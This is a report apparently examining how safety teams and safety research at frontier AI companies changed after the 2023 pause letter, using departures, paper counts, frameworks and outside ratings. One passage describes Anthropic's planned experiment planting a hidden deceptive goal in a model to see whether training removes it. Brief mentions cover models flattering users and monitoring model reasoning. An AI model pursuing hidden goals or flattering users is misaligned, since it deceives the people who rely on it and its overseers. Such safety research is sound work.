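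On the second reading, moving safety staff closer to development helps only if they have the authority to change what happens there. OpenAI's slowdown of a model in August 2026 shows that someone there can still stop work, but the company has not said who made the decision. Earlier signs were less encouraging. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, though OpenAI told Obsolete that this description was not very fair. That same month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

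The second version of the Preparedness Framework explains how the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee make decisions, but it does not name the group's members. A useful record would list each launch that safety staff advised against, what they asked for and what OpenAI did. Even a yearly total would help, although a low number could mean either that staff had fixed problems early or that they had given up objecting.

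The available reports on compute fit the first reading better, but they don't cover the period after the Superalignment team ended. If OpenAI gave its safety researchers more chips after 2024, it could easily show this by publishing the figures.

The first reading fits 2024 well for one kind of work, research on controlling AI much more capable than people. Since then, OpenAI may have put more people on safety work, as it says, while giving them less independence, as its critics say. A larger staff does not guarantee that any of them can delay a launch.

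### Why departures mislead

Much of the evidence that safety became a lower priority comes from news of people leaving, which is a biased sample of staffing changes. A well-known researcher's resignation gives reporters a name, a date and often a public statement, while the hiring of 20 engineers to test a company's models usually goes unreported.

OpenAI added to its safety research by hiring Korbak and Balesni after they had co-led a 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models. But most readers did not learn that the two men worked there until OpenAI fired them.

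News of departures can make a growing safety department look like it is shrinking, and it can miss a fall in the share of staff who work on safety. Suppose a department of 150 people loses 30 in a year, four of them well known, and hires 80. It has grown by a third to 200 people, but the news that year covers only the four resignations. If instead nobody leaves or joins the department while the company doubles in size, the safety share of staff falls by half with no departures to report.

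News coverage also keeps a running list of departures. In October 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) presented Brundage's exit as part of a series, and Gizmodo listed earlier exits and team closures when it reported Heidecke's exit. These events did happen, but the list can only get longer because no article offsets the departures against the people who have joined since.

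The reasons that departing employees give are also a biased sample. People who resign in protest have more reason to write about it than people who leave for a better salary or a rest. But fear of the consequences can keep critics quiet. In 2024 Kokotajlo gave up OpenAI shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement never to criticize the company. People who did sign may have had similar complaints.

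People outside the safety teams also left OpenAI. Business Insider counted 12 executives who left in 2026, including the chief revenue officer and the head of the applications business, according to The Next Web's August article. If a fifth of all senior staff leave each year, losing a fifth of the senior safety staff would not be evidence of a problem specific to safety. A fair test would compare yearly departure rates for safety staff and other researchers of similar seniority, and count new hires in both groups. OpenAI has the personnel records to do this, and outsiders could attempt a rough version using employment dates on LinkedIn.

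## How safety teams changed at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has more groups doing safety work than it had in early 2023, and several people who left OpenAI's safety teams have joined it. Google DeepMind has a larger safety research team inside a new safety organization. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and spread the members across other groups. xAI did not exist when the pause letter came out. It later built a small safety team, but by February 2026 the people known to lead it had left.

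### Anthropic's teams

Safety research was central to Anthropic before the pause letter. Vox reports that all seven founders had worked at OpenAI and say they left because they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. Two weeks before the letter, Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that safety research was urgently important and that many public and private bodies should support it.

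In July 2023, a Vox reporter watched Anthropic's alignment team plan an experiment by one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger. He wanted to build a version of Claude with a stated goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then apply the standard training based on human ratings and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder, warned Hubinger that this training might remove it.

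Kaplan also told Vox that the main obstacle to safety research was a lack of chances to experiment on the most advanced models. On this view, a safety team needs a company that builds such models, and the company needs billions of dollars. Vox noted that this is a convenient belief for a company trying to raise billions. It also means that Anthropic always planned to expand its safety teams alongside its other work, whereas the people who asked for a pause wanted safety work to expand instead of that other work.

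| Group | Started | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Before the pause letter | Understanding how language models work internally |
| Alignment | Before the pause letter | Training and testing Claude to be honest and harmless |
| Societal Impacts | Before the pause letter | Studying how people use AI |
| Frontier Red Team | 2023 | Studying what advanced models mean for hacking, biological threats and autonomous systems |
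| Safeguards Research | Early 2025 | Finding defenses against misuse |
| Anthropic Institute | March 2026 | Studying AI's effects on society, the economy and security |

Anthropic's alignment team has added specialties. By early 2024 Hubinger led a group called Alignment Stress-Testing, whose job included looking for mistakes in the company's approach to safety. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman describes leading another safety research group there with a broad, long-term mandate. Jan Leike joined from OpenAI in May 2024 and became a leader of Anthropic's alignment research.

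The institute in the last row of the table was formed partly from existing Anthropic teams. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reports that it began with about 30 people from the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and the economics research team. Anthropic still listed all three as research teams in July 2026, so adding the institute's staff to theirs would probably count the same people twice. The institute also brought in some outsiders, including the economist Anton Korinek from the University of Virginia.

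### Anthropic's safety staff beside the whole company

Nobody has published a count of Anthropic's safety staff for 2023, but Pasricha's figures suggest that the whole company had about 85 employees at the start of that year. In July 2026, Anthropic reported having hundreds of safety staff, at least on a broad definition of safety work. That is more than twice as many, even if everyone at the company had worked on safety in early 2023.

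The share of Anthropic's employees who work on safety has very likely fallen. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and seems to have had 85 in early 2023. If 16 of those 85 (19%) worked on safety, Anthropic would now need about 1,000 safety staff to keep the same share, which is more than "hundreds" normally means. Sixteen is also a low guess, since the company was already doing interpretability, alignment and societal impacts research. The share of research staff who work on safety may have fallen less.

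Some of the growth is in work that also improves the product. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the team that studies the risks of AI models also develops the ideal persona for Claude. A pleasant and honest persona may well make Claude safer, but customers like it too. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company is keeping its safety and interpretability research in-house, instead of moving it to its new charitable fund, because the research has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit.

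### The 2026 departures from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Safeguards Research at Anthropic since it began, resigned on February 9, 2026. He had worked on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on why models flatter their users. In his resignation letter, he warned that the world was in danger and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not accuse Anthropic of any particular failing, according to HackerNoon's *アントロピックの安全性と成長に関する380億ドルの質問*.

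HackerNoon links Sharma's resignation to commercial pressure because Anthropic released a new model days before it and announced $30 billion in new funding three days after. The timing is weak evidence for this plausible theory, since a company growing this fast has a launch or a funding round close to almost any date. Sharma's letter is better evidence of strain between Anthropic's values and its work than of any cut to his team. Anthropic was still trying to hire for related work that July.

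Two more researchers left in late summer. Joe Benton left around the end of August. He had led the Scalable Oversight team, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. He wrote on X that companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026). He wanted to inform the public from outside the company.

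Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, saying that neither the company nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The radio station WDBO describes the person who resigned that day only as one of Anthropic's researchers. If Coxon did not work on safety, his departure did not reduce the safety teams' staff.

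Hubinger, who stayed, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was doing its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Davis quotes the exchange in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. Hubinger's statement is more worrying evidence about Anthropic's safety work than the resignations are, because he leads part of that work and has no departure to justify. After at least three and a half years of growth, the teams had not solved the hardest problem they were set up to study.

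Benton and Coxon objected mainly to the race between companies, whereas Leike had objected to how OpenAI treated his team. A company could double its safety budget without addressing Benton's or Coxon's complaint. Their departures are therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic gave its safety teams enough people or chips.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Report

In October 2026 Anthropic published its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the first in a planned annual series on how well it is keeping to its charter. The report has five goals, which Anthropic calls pillars. The first, "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", describes what Anthropic hopes to achieve. Hubinger had written a month earlier that the company was not clearly on track to do so.

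According to the safety chapter, filters that stop attackers sometimes also block legitimate researchers. Biologists and security specialists can apply for verification to get around the blocks, but a review can take days or weeks, and not every product offers verification. Anthropic has reduced false alarms, though many researchers still run into them.

This passage describes safety work that grows with the number of customers. Someone has to check applicants, set rules and correct filters. The waits may mean that Anthropic has too few reviewers, but slow paperwork could also cause them. Better tools could shorten the waits without any hiring, so the length of the queue is a poor measure of the number of staff.

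Anthropic's misuse report, published that September, gives more detail about what safeguards staff do. It describes operations that investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons and six involving software for conventional weapons. Safety researchers who study future models would not normally do this work, and a company with few customers would have little need for it.

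In her foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she does not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". The report closes with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The trust's first members in 2023 included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. He left in 2024 for a government job, and none of the four trustees in October 2025 was a career alignment researcher. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It is better placed to judge whether Anthropic follows its charter than whether the alignment team has enough people.

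### Google DeepMind

In early 2023 DeepMind was a research company owned by Google, with an alignment team of perhaps 16 to 26 people. Google also had another AI lab, Google Brain, and several teams elsewhere that worked on fairness, privacy and the responsible use of AI. In April 2023, a month after the pause letter, Google merged DeepMind and Brain into Google DeepMind.

In February 2024, Google DeepMind formed an organization called AI Safety and Alignment, led by Anca Dragan, a robotics and AI professor at the University of California, Berkeley. TechCrunch reported at the time that it combined existing safety teams with new groups of researchers and engineers, but Google DeepMind did not say how many of the staff were new.

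By August 2024, Google DeepMind's safety organization had three main parts. The AGI safety and alignment team, led day to day by Rohin Shah and colleagues, studied severe risks from more advanced systems. Another group trained the current Gemini models to behave safely, and a smaller one worked on how AI should handle people's differing values. Only the first group has reported how fast it grew. The Gemini group probably grew too, because Gemini was new and its safety training had become a large job, but that growth would reflect Google's product needs as much as its concern for safety.

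Two months after Dragan's organization began, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams joined Google's central Trust and Safety department. These transfers make any count of Google DeepMind's safety staff hard to interpret. For example, if a safety organization of 80 people took in 120 from another part of the company, its staff would grow to 200 without Google hiring anyone.

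Whether the 120 belong in the count also depends on what they work on. Delaney and colleagues would include those who study how to prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, but not those who check whether an image search treats people of different skin colors equally. Under any definition, a usable trend would have to cover all of Google in both 2023 and 2026.

Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team was still active in July 2026, although many other Google teams had taken on parts of its work. This is a more convincing case of integration than OpenAI's team closures, because Google kept its specialist team while spreading the work. Someone who disagrees with a product team about a risk can still turn to colleagues whose main job is to study it.

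### Meta

Meta created its Responsible AI team in 2019 to look for problems in its AI systems, such as training data that represented some groups of people poorly. The team still existed in early 2023, but Business Insider reported that layoffs and a reorganization had greatly weakened it that year and left it with little freedom to act.

In November 2023, eight months after the pause letter, The Information reported that Meta was splitting up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group that built generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI across the company and that it would continue investing in safe development. It said the change would bring the staff closer to its products, a reason Google and OpenAI have since given for similar changes.

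Meta did safety work on Llama, its family of models at the time, within its generative AI group, and no single team replaced the old one. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a free model that other developers could use to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. In 2025 Meta gathered much of its AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By February 2026 the unit had a director of alignment, Summer Yue, who had come from the data company Scale AI.

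Whether safety work at Meta grew or shrank depends heavily on how it is defined. If the definition includes fairness and other present harms, Meta broke up its main safety team in the year of the pause letter, and outsiders don't know how much of the team's work continued. Meta had little work on severe risks from advanced AI at the time, so under a definition limited to those risks, its appointment of a director of alignment suggests a small increase. Glass.ai's count and the study by Delaney and colleagues both left Meta out, so outsiders know less about its safety staff than about those of the other large companies.

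Google moved its responsibility staff into an organization that already had a dedicated safety research team, whereas Meta moved most of its team into a product group, where deadlines and managers' priorities could gradually draw people into other work. The team's former members may all have continued their previous work, but Meta has not published anything that would confirm this.

### xAI

Elon Musk announced xAI four months after signing the pause letter. He presented it as a safer alternative to the existing companies, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, advised it. xAI was new, so any safety staff it hired were an increase, but it also added a competitor to the AI race, which Musk had wanted to pause.

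By 2025 xAI had a small safety team. Norman Mu, who led it, later wrote on X that it had produced the company's first risk management framework, model cards (documents that describe a model and its risks) and rounds of safety training. Mu left around the end of 2025, as did Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behavior. Soon afterward, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of real women and children on a large scale, and the company faced a worldwide outcry.

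Jimmy Ba, an xAI cofounder who led research and safety, left on February 10, 2026, a day after another cofounder, Tony Wu. Half of the company's 12 founders had then left, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). In the part of his post that Fortune quotes, Ba thanked Musk and did not mention safety.

*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, Hayden Field's report for The Verge that week, quoted a former employee who had left earlier in the year: "Safety is a dead org at xAI." A second former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in either the image model or the chatbot, according to Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*. That person also believed Musk was trying to make the model more "unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship.

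Both sources were anonymous and had just left xAI, which they also criticized for copying its rivals. "Zero safety" is probably an exaggeration, since Glass.ai included xAI in its count of safety staff the following month. But their main claim fits what is known from named people. Four of the people in charge of safety had left within a few months, and Musk's reorganization that week reportedly did not include a safety group.

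Musk answered that safety was everyone's job at xAI. Anthropic has made a similar claim, but it also has specialist teams. If everyone is responsible for safety and nobody specializes in it, a company with 2,000 employees could report 2,000 safety staff or none. This arrangement can work for simple precautions, such as not sharing passwords, but it is much less likely to work for testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, which takes a specialist weeks.

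Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he complained repeatedly to his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety in Grok. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim now runs a think tank on AI safety. His claims are unproven, and he has an interest in winning the case. If they are true, making safety everyone's job at xAI did not protect an engineer who raised concerns about it.

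### Where teams grew and where they shrank

| Company | Early 2023 | Main changes | Safety staff since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interpretability, alignment and societal impacts research | New red-team and safeguards groups | Up, but very likely down as a share of all staff |
| Google DeepMind | A small alignment team, with responsibility teams elsewhere in Google | A new safety organization and transfers from Google Research, both in 2024 | Up in one research team until August 2024, otherwise unknown |
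| Meta | A Responsible AI team | Split up in November 2023 | Unknown |
| xAI | Did not exist | A small team by 2025, whose leaders had left by February 2026 | Up from zero, then apparently down |

Anthropic has the clearest increase and xAI the clearest decline. If xAI had a few dozen safety staff and lost them all, Anthropic's growth would easily outweigh the loss in a combined total. But Anthropic's safeguards do not run on Grok, so the total can rise while the least careful company becomes more dangerous.

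Percentage growth also depends on a team's age and starting size. xAI went from no safety staff to some, so its percentage growth can't be calculated, while Google DeepMind's research team grew by 90% from about 20 people. Anthropic started with a strong safety program, so the same number of new people would produce a lower growth rate. For comparing companies, the number of staff added and the safety team's current share of the workforce are more informative than percentage growth.

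### Moves between companies

When a safety researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the total number of safety staff at frontier AI companies stays the same. News reports usually cover one side of the move, so one report can present it as a loss for safety and a later one as a gain.

| Person | Earlier company | Later company | Date of the later job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic | May 2024 |
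| John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic | August 2024 |
| Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | OpenAI | February 2026 |
| Matt Botvinick | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | By March 2026 |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Anthropic | By March 2026 |

Five of these six moves were to Anthropic. The list covers only well-known people, and not all of them fit a narrow definition of safety staff. Carlini studies attacks on AI systems, while Hitzig and Botvinick joined the Anthropic Institute to study AI's effects on society. Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only about six months.

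Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported on February 16 that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the past week. Hitzig quit OpenAI that month over its plans for advertising, and in March Anthropic named her among the first hires of its institute.

The five known transfers from rivals cannot explain much of Anthropic's growth. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff there in March 2026, so those five make up 4% of the total. Lesser-known people have surely moved too, but even 30 arrivals from rivals would be only about a quarter of the staff. Most of Anthropic's safety staff must have come from universities, nonprofits, other industries or other jobs inside the company.

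A transfer between companies can still lead to a net increase if the first company fills the vacancy from outside the group. When OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic, the companies' combined safety staff did not change. If Anthropic then replaced him with a university researcher, the companies together gained one person and the university lost one. Neither step would increase McAleese's estimate, which covers the whole field.

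When researchers change companies, the amount they get done can also change. Leike's team at OpenAI had struggled to get compute, so if Anthropic gave him more, his move increased the amount of safety research without increasing the number of researchers. But concentrating safety researchers at one company leaves its rivals with fewer people who can test their models or object to a launch. Published research only partly makes up for that, because a company that copies a training method from a paper still needs someone who understands it well enough to notice when it fails.

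Sharma, Benton and Coxon did not join a rival, so their exits lowered the number of people at frontier AI companies until Anthropic replaced them. Benton said he would keep working outside the company to reduce the danger from AI, so a count of company staff alone would overstate the loss of people doing that work.

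## What published research and outside ratings show

Outsiders cannot see the companies' safety budgets or reliably count their safety staff, so researchers often look at what safety teams produce. Papers are public and dated, and can be counted by the same rule across years and companies. Other groups grade the companies' written policies and how much they disclose. Counts of safety papers have risen since 2023, but at OpenAI and Google DeepMind the numbers of papers and specialist staff moved in opposite directions.

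### Counts of safety papers

In a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney and colleagues collected papers up to July 2024 from the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They added preprints whose title contained certain safety terms and whose first author listed one of the companies as an employer. Of the 80 papers in total, 31 were on human feedback, 19 on interpretability (most of them from Anthropic), 10 on making models robust to unusual inputs and 9 on tests for dangerous abilities. Only one was about building small misbehaving models to study them, and none was about keeping control of an AI that might be working against its developer or about risks that arise when AI systems interact.

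Some of these gaps come from the search rules. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, but the search missed such work when the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the search terms.

The total is also uncertain. Delaney and colleagues first reported 61 papers, then corrected the number to 80, a 31% increase, after finding a fault in their code. Even 80 may be too low. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, Arthur Conmy wrote that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output.

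A later count covers more companies and gives yearly figures. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled it up to July 2025 for his website AI Lab Watch, and the Future of Life Institute extended it to the end of May 2026. It includes technical research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from models with the wrong goals. It leaves out the documents that companies publish with each new model and papers on chatbots' factual errors.

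| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 22 | 39 | 39 | 23 | 123 |

The combined total rose by 77% from 2023 to 2024, stayed level in 2025, and would reach about 55 in 2026 if the companies kept up the pace of the first five months. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is the most reliable of these changes because one person compiled the counts for both years. The count has no figure for 2022, and some of the 2023 papers must describe work that began before the pause letter, so it cannot show whether output changed when the letter came out.

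Paper counts are also a poor guide to staffing. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and August 2024, while the company's safety papers fell from 13 in 2023 to 11 in 2024. OpenAI lost about half its specialists in the long-term risks of AGI in 2024 and closed its Superalignment team, yet its safety papers rose from 2 to 12. People who had already left probably wrote some of those 12, since a paper can appear months after the research ends. With numbers this small, a few delayed papers can also reverse a trend.

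xAI's zero over almost three years is more informative. A company can do safety work without publishing it, but a sizable safety research team would probably have produced at least one paper in that time.

### Safety's share of published research

A company may publish more safety papers simply because it publishes more of everything. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) measured safety research as a share of published work on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. Of 2,157 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, 383 (18%) were on safety and reliability. When the researchers divided the credit for joint papers, so that a company employing two of a paper's four authors got half a paper, the companies' share was 16%, compared with 12% at six leading American universities.

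The 16% mostly reflects Google, which accounts for 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers after the adjustment, compared with 62 for Anthropic and 64 for OpenAI. It also combines more than three years before the pause letter with two years after it. The definition is much broader than the one used for the yearly counts, since it includes policy research and work on models already in use.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) tracks safety's share of each company's publications over time. Finke collected 86 posts from Anthropic's website, 59 from OpenAI's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's list of papers, and had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. Safety's share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's number of safety papers rose even as their share fell, possibly because its other publications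 grew faster.

Readers found two serious problems with the method. The search left out Anthropic's alignment blog, and one reader listed 15 posts that had appeared only there, which is a lot compared with the sample of 86. Another reader pointed out in the comments on Finke's post that the companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects. If it publishes all the safety projects and 10 of the capability projects, safety makes up 50% of its publications. If it publishes 30 capability projects instead, the figure drops to 25%, even though its staffing hasn't changed.

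Finke accepted much of this, and had already said that the analysis was accurate but that what it measured had a doubtful connection to what readers want to know. The same objection applies to the 16%. A share of published research can rise because a company has become more secretive about its main business.

### Why output can change without a change in effort

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that both companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, and that the drop was especially steep at Google DeepMind. They mention two likely reasons: the company may be withholding results from competitors, and it has moved from pure research toward building Gemini. Finke also reports that safety researchers there said it had become harder to get permission to publish. That could explain why the company published fewer safety papers while its safety team grew.

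Delaney and colleagues expect research on resisting attacks to go unpublished especially often, because a paper about a defense can help people get around it. Few papers cover everyday safeguards. Only four in the whole collection that Strauss and colleagues studied, including the university papers, dealt with moderation and filtering. Much of the companies' recent safety hiring seems to be for this kind of work, so they could double their safeguards staff without adding a paper to any of these counts.

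Safety teams have also changed where they publish. OpenAI started an alignment blog in December 2025 for research still in progress. It told the Future of Life Institute that it now reports tests of whether people can follow a model's reasoning in its system cards, the documents released with new models. A new kind of test may first appear in a research paper and later become a routine section of a system card. The yearly count excludes system cards, so it can fall even as the amount of testing rises.

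Research done with outside groups is hard to attribute. Anthropic pays and mentors outside researchers for four months at a time, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentor others through the training program MATS. If a MATS participant is the first author of the resulting paper, the rule that Delaney and colleagues applied to preprints could exclude it. Dividing the credit by author would give the company only a fraction. A safety team that spent half its time mentoring might therefore seem to have become less productive.

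### Written safety frameworks

From 2023 on, companies also adopted safety frameworks, documents that describe which dangerous abilities they will test for and what precautions each would require. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its framework in 2024, and Meta and xAI now have frameworks too.

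In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to take the required precautions. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, published in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic will now delay development as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. The company argues that the danger depends on what several developers do, and that holding back alone could be counterproductive.

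Other companies have also loosened their commitments. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Reviewers for the institute judged that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

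The original promise gave Anthropic a commercial reason to staff its safety teams, because too little safety work could have stopped the next model. The new version weakens that reason, though Anthropic still delayed a model later in 2026 to improve security. The frameworks have become more demanding in other ways. Anthropic must now write risk reports and, in some cases, give them to an outside reviewer, and Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation and the use of models inside the company.

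A detailed framework is evidence of at least some staff, because somebody has to do the work it describes. But a company can write one in a few months and keep it in force after the people who wrote it have left. The leaders of the team that produced xAI's August 2025 framework had left by February 2026, and the institute's reviewers later found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. OpenAI published the second version of its framework in April 2025, when it seems to have had no head of Preparedness.

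In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how far they had carried out their own frameworks.

| Company | Latest framework, as of June 2026 | Company's answer | Reviewers' grade for the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Substantially implemented | B- |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Implementation in progress | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Fully implemented | C |
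| Meta | April 2026 | Substantially implemented | C- |
| xAI | August 2025 | No answer | D |

OpenAI was still implementing its framework a year after revising it and more than two years after first adopting one, but it received a higher grade than Google DeepMind, which said it had fully implemented its own. OpenAI may have answered more candidly, but the grades do not measure how much of the promised work each company has done.

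Reviewers noted that no company had run a human uplift trial, one of the most expensive kinds of safety work, on the flagship model they assessed. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the AI's help. Researchers must recruit participants and supervise them for days or weeks, so running a trial is better evidence that a company will spend money on safety than publishing another policy.

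### The AI Safety Index

The grades for frameworks come from one of six sections in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The others cover risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven reviewers read the evidence the institute has gathered, decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and give each company a letter grade in the sections they know best. The institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0), averages the reviewers' grades within each section, and then averages the six sections.

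The forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* quotes an IEEE Spectrum article that includes grades from the first edition, in 2024. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the winter edition, which came out in December 2025.

| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
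| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had better grades in December 2025 than in 2024. xAI got a D, which could be a rise, a fall or no change, since its 2024 grade was given only as "D+ or lower", a range that extends to an F. After that, the grades mostly stopped rising. OpenAI's fall in 2026 was smaller than the letter grade suggests, because it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. If five reviewers graded a section, OpenAI would have kept its C+ had one of them given it a B- instead of a C. The institute had also added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which have little to do with the size of a safety team.

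A company's safety work can also grow without raising its grade. The institute expects a company's plans for extreme risks to become more sophisticated as its ambitions grow, so a company might have to expand its safety work every year just to keep a C.

The institute organized the pause letter, and one of its seven reviewers, Stuart Russell, was consulted on the text. The institute therefore has a stake in how the companies appear. The 37 indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could lose marks for rejecting that policy even if it employed many safety researchers. But the institute publishes the evidence given to reviewers, so readers can check a grade against it.

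For the index, the institute asked each company for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on its safety teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams without giving numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported more than 10 people. The institute also says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. The overall grade therefore cannot show whether a company's safety staff or spending increased.

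### Falling transparency

Since October 2023, Stanford researchers have scored AI developers on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their models and business. They rated ten companies that month and found them lacking in transparency, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was 41 out of 100, down 17 points from the year before but 4 above the 2023 average.

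Part of the drop comes from stricter criteria. Stanford CRFM added indicators and raised the standard for several old ones. It also rated 13 companies, four of them new, including xAI, but the newcomers alone are unlikely to explain the fall. If the other nine had kept the previous average of 58, the four would have needed to average below 3 points to bring the overall figure down to 41. The returning companies' scores therefore very likely fell too, though the stricter criteria could account for some or all of that.

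If the companies have also become more secretive about safety research, paper counts for 2025 and 2026 miss more of it than counts for 2023 do, and the true increase would be larger than the rise from 22 papers to 39. General transparency scores don't show whether this happened, because a company may hide its training data and chip use but still publish safety research that improves its reputation.

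## Whether the 2023 pause letter caused the changes

Frontier AI companies expanded some of their safety work after March 2023, but no public evidence shows that the pause letter caused this. The letter probably helped turn AI into a political issue, and governments then pressed the companies for promises. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case. Its basic plan, one of its two leaders and the core of its staff were in place before the letter, so the letter could have affected the team's resources and publicity but not the original idea.

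### The case for influence

Several safety initiatives followed the letter within eight months. Others came shortly before it, along with two product releases that also drew attention to AI.

| Date | Event | Direct result for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI publishes a plan to have AI do alignment research | Research jobs advertised |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Much more work on training with human feedback |
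| Early March 2023 | Anthropic publishes *Core views on AI safety* | A statement of existing plans |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | None |
| March 22, 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter | None |
| May 30, 2023 | Three chief executives sign the extinction statement | None |
| July 5, 2023 | OpenAI announces Superalignment | A team of about 20 and a pledge of compute |
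| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | Promises on testing and security, without figures for staff or money |
| July 26, 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum | An industry body, which announced a research fund in October |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | New tests and precautions to carry out |
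| November 1–2, 2023 | The UK hosts a summit on AI safety | A declaration by 28 countries |

Six months after the letter, Axios reported that the debate over it had deepened public unease about AI. Voters were telling pollsters they were worried, the White House had gathered technology executives to make safety commitments, and regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules. Anthony Aguirre, who organized the letter, was "pretty hopeful" about the UK summit as a way to slow AI down, but he called the White House commitments "not nearly up to the task".

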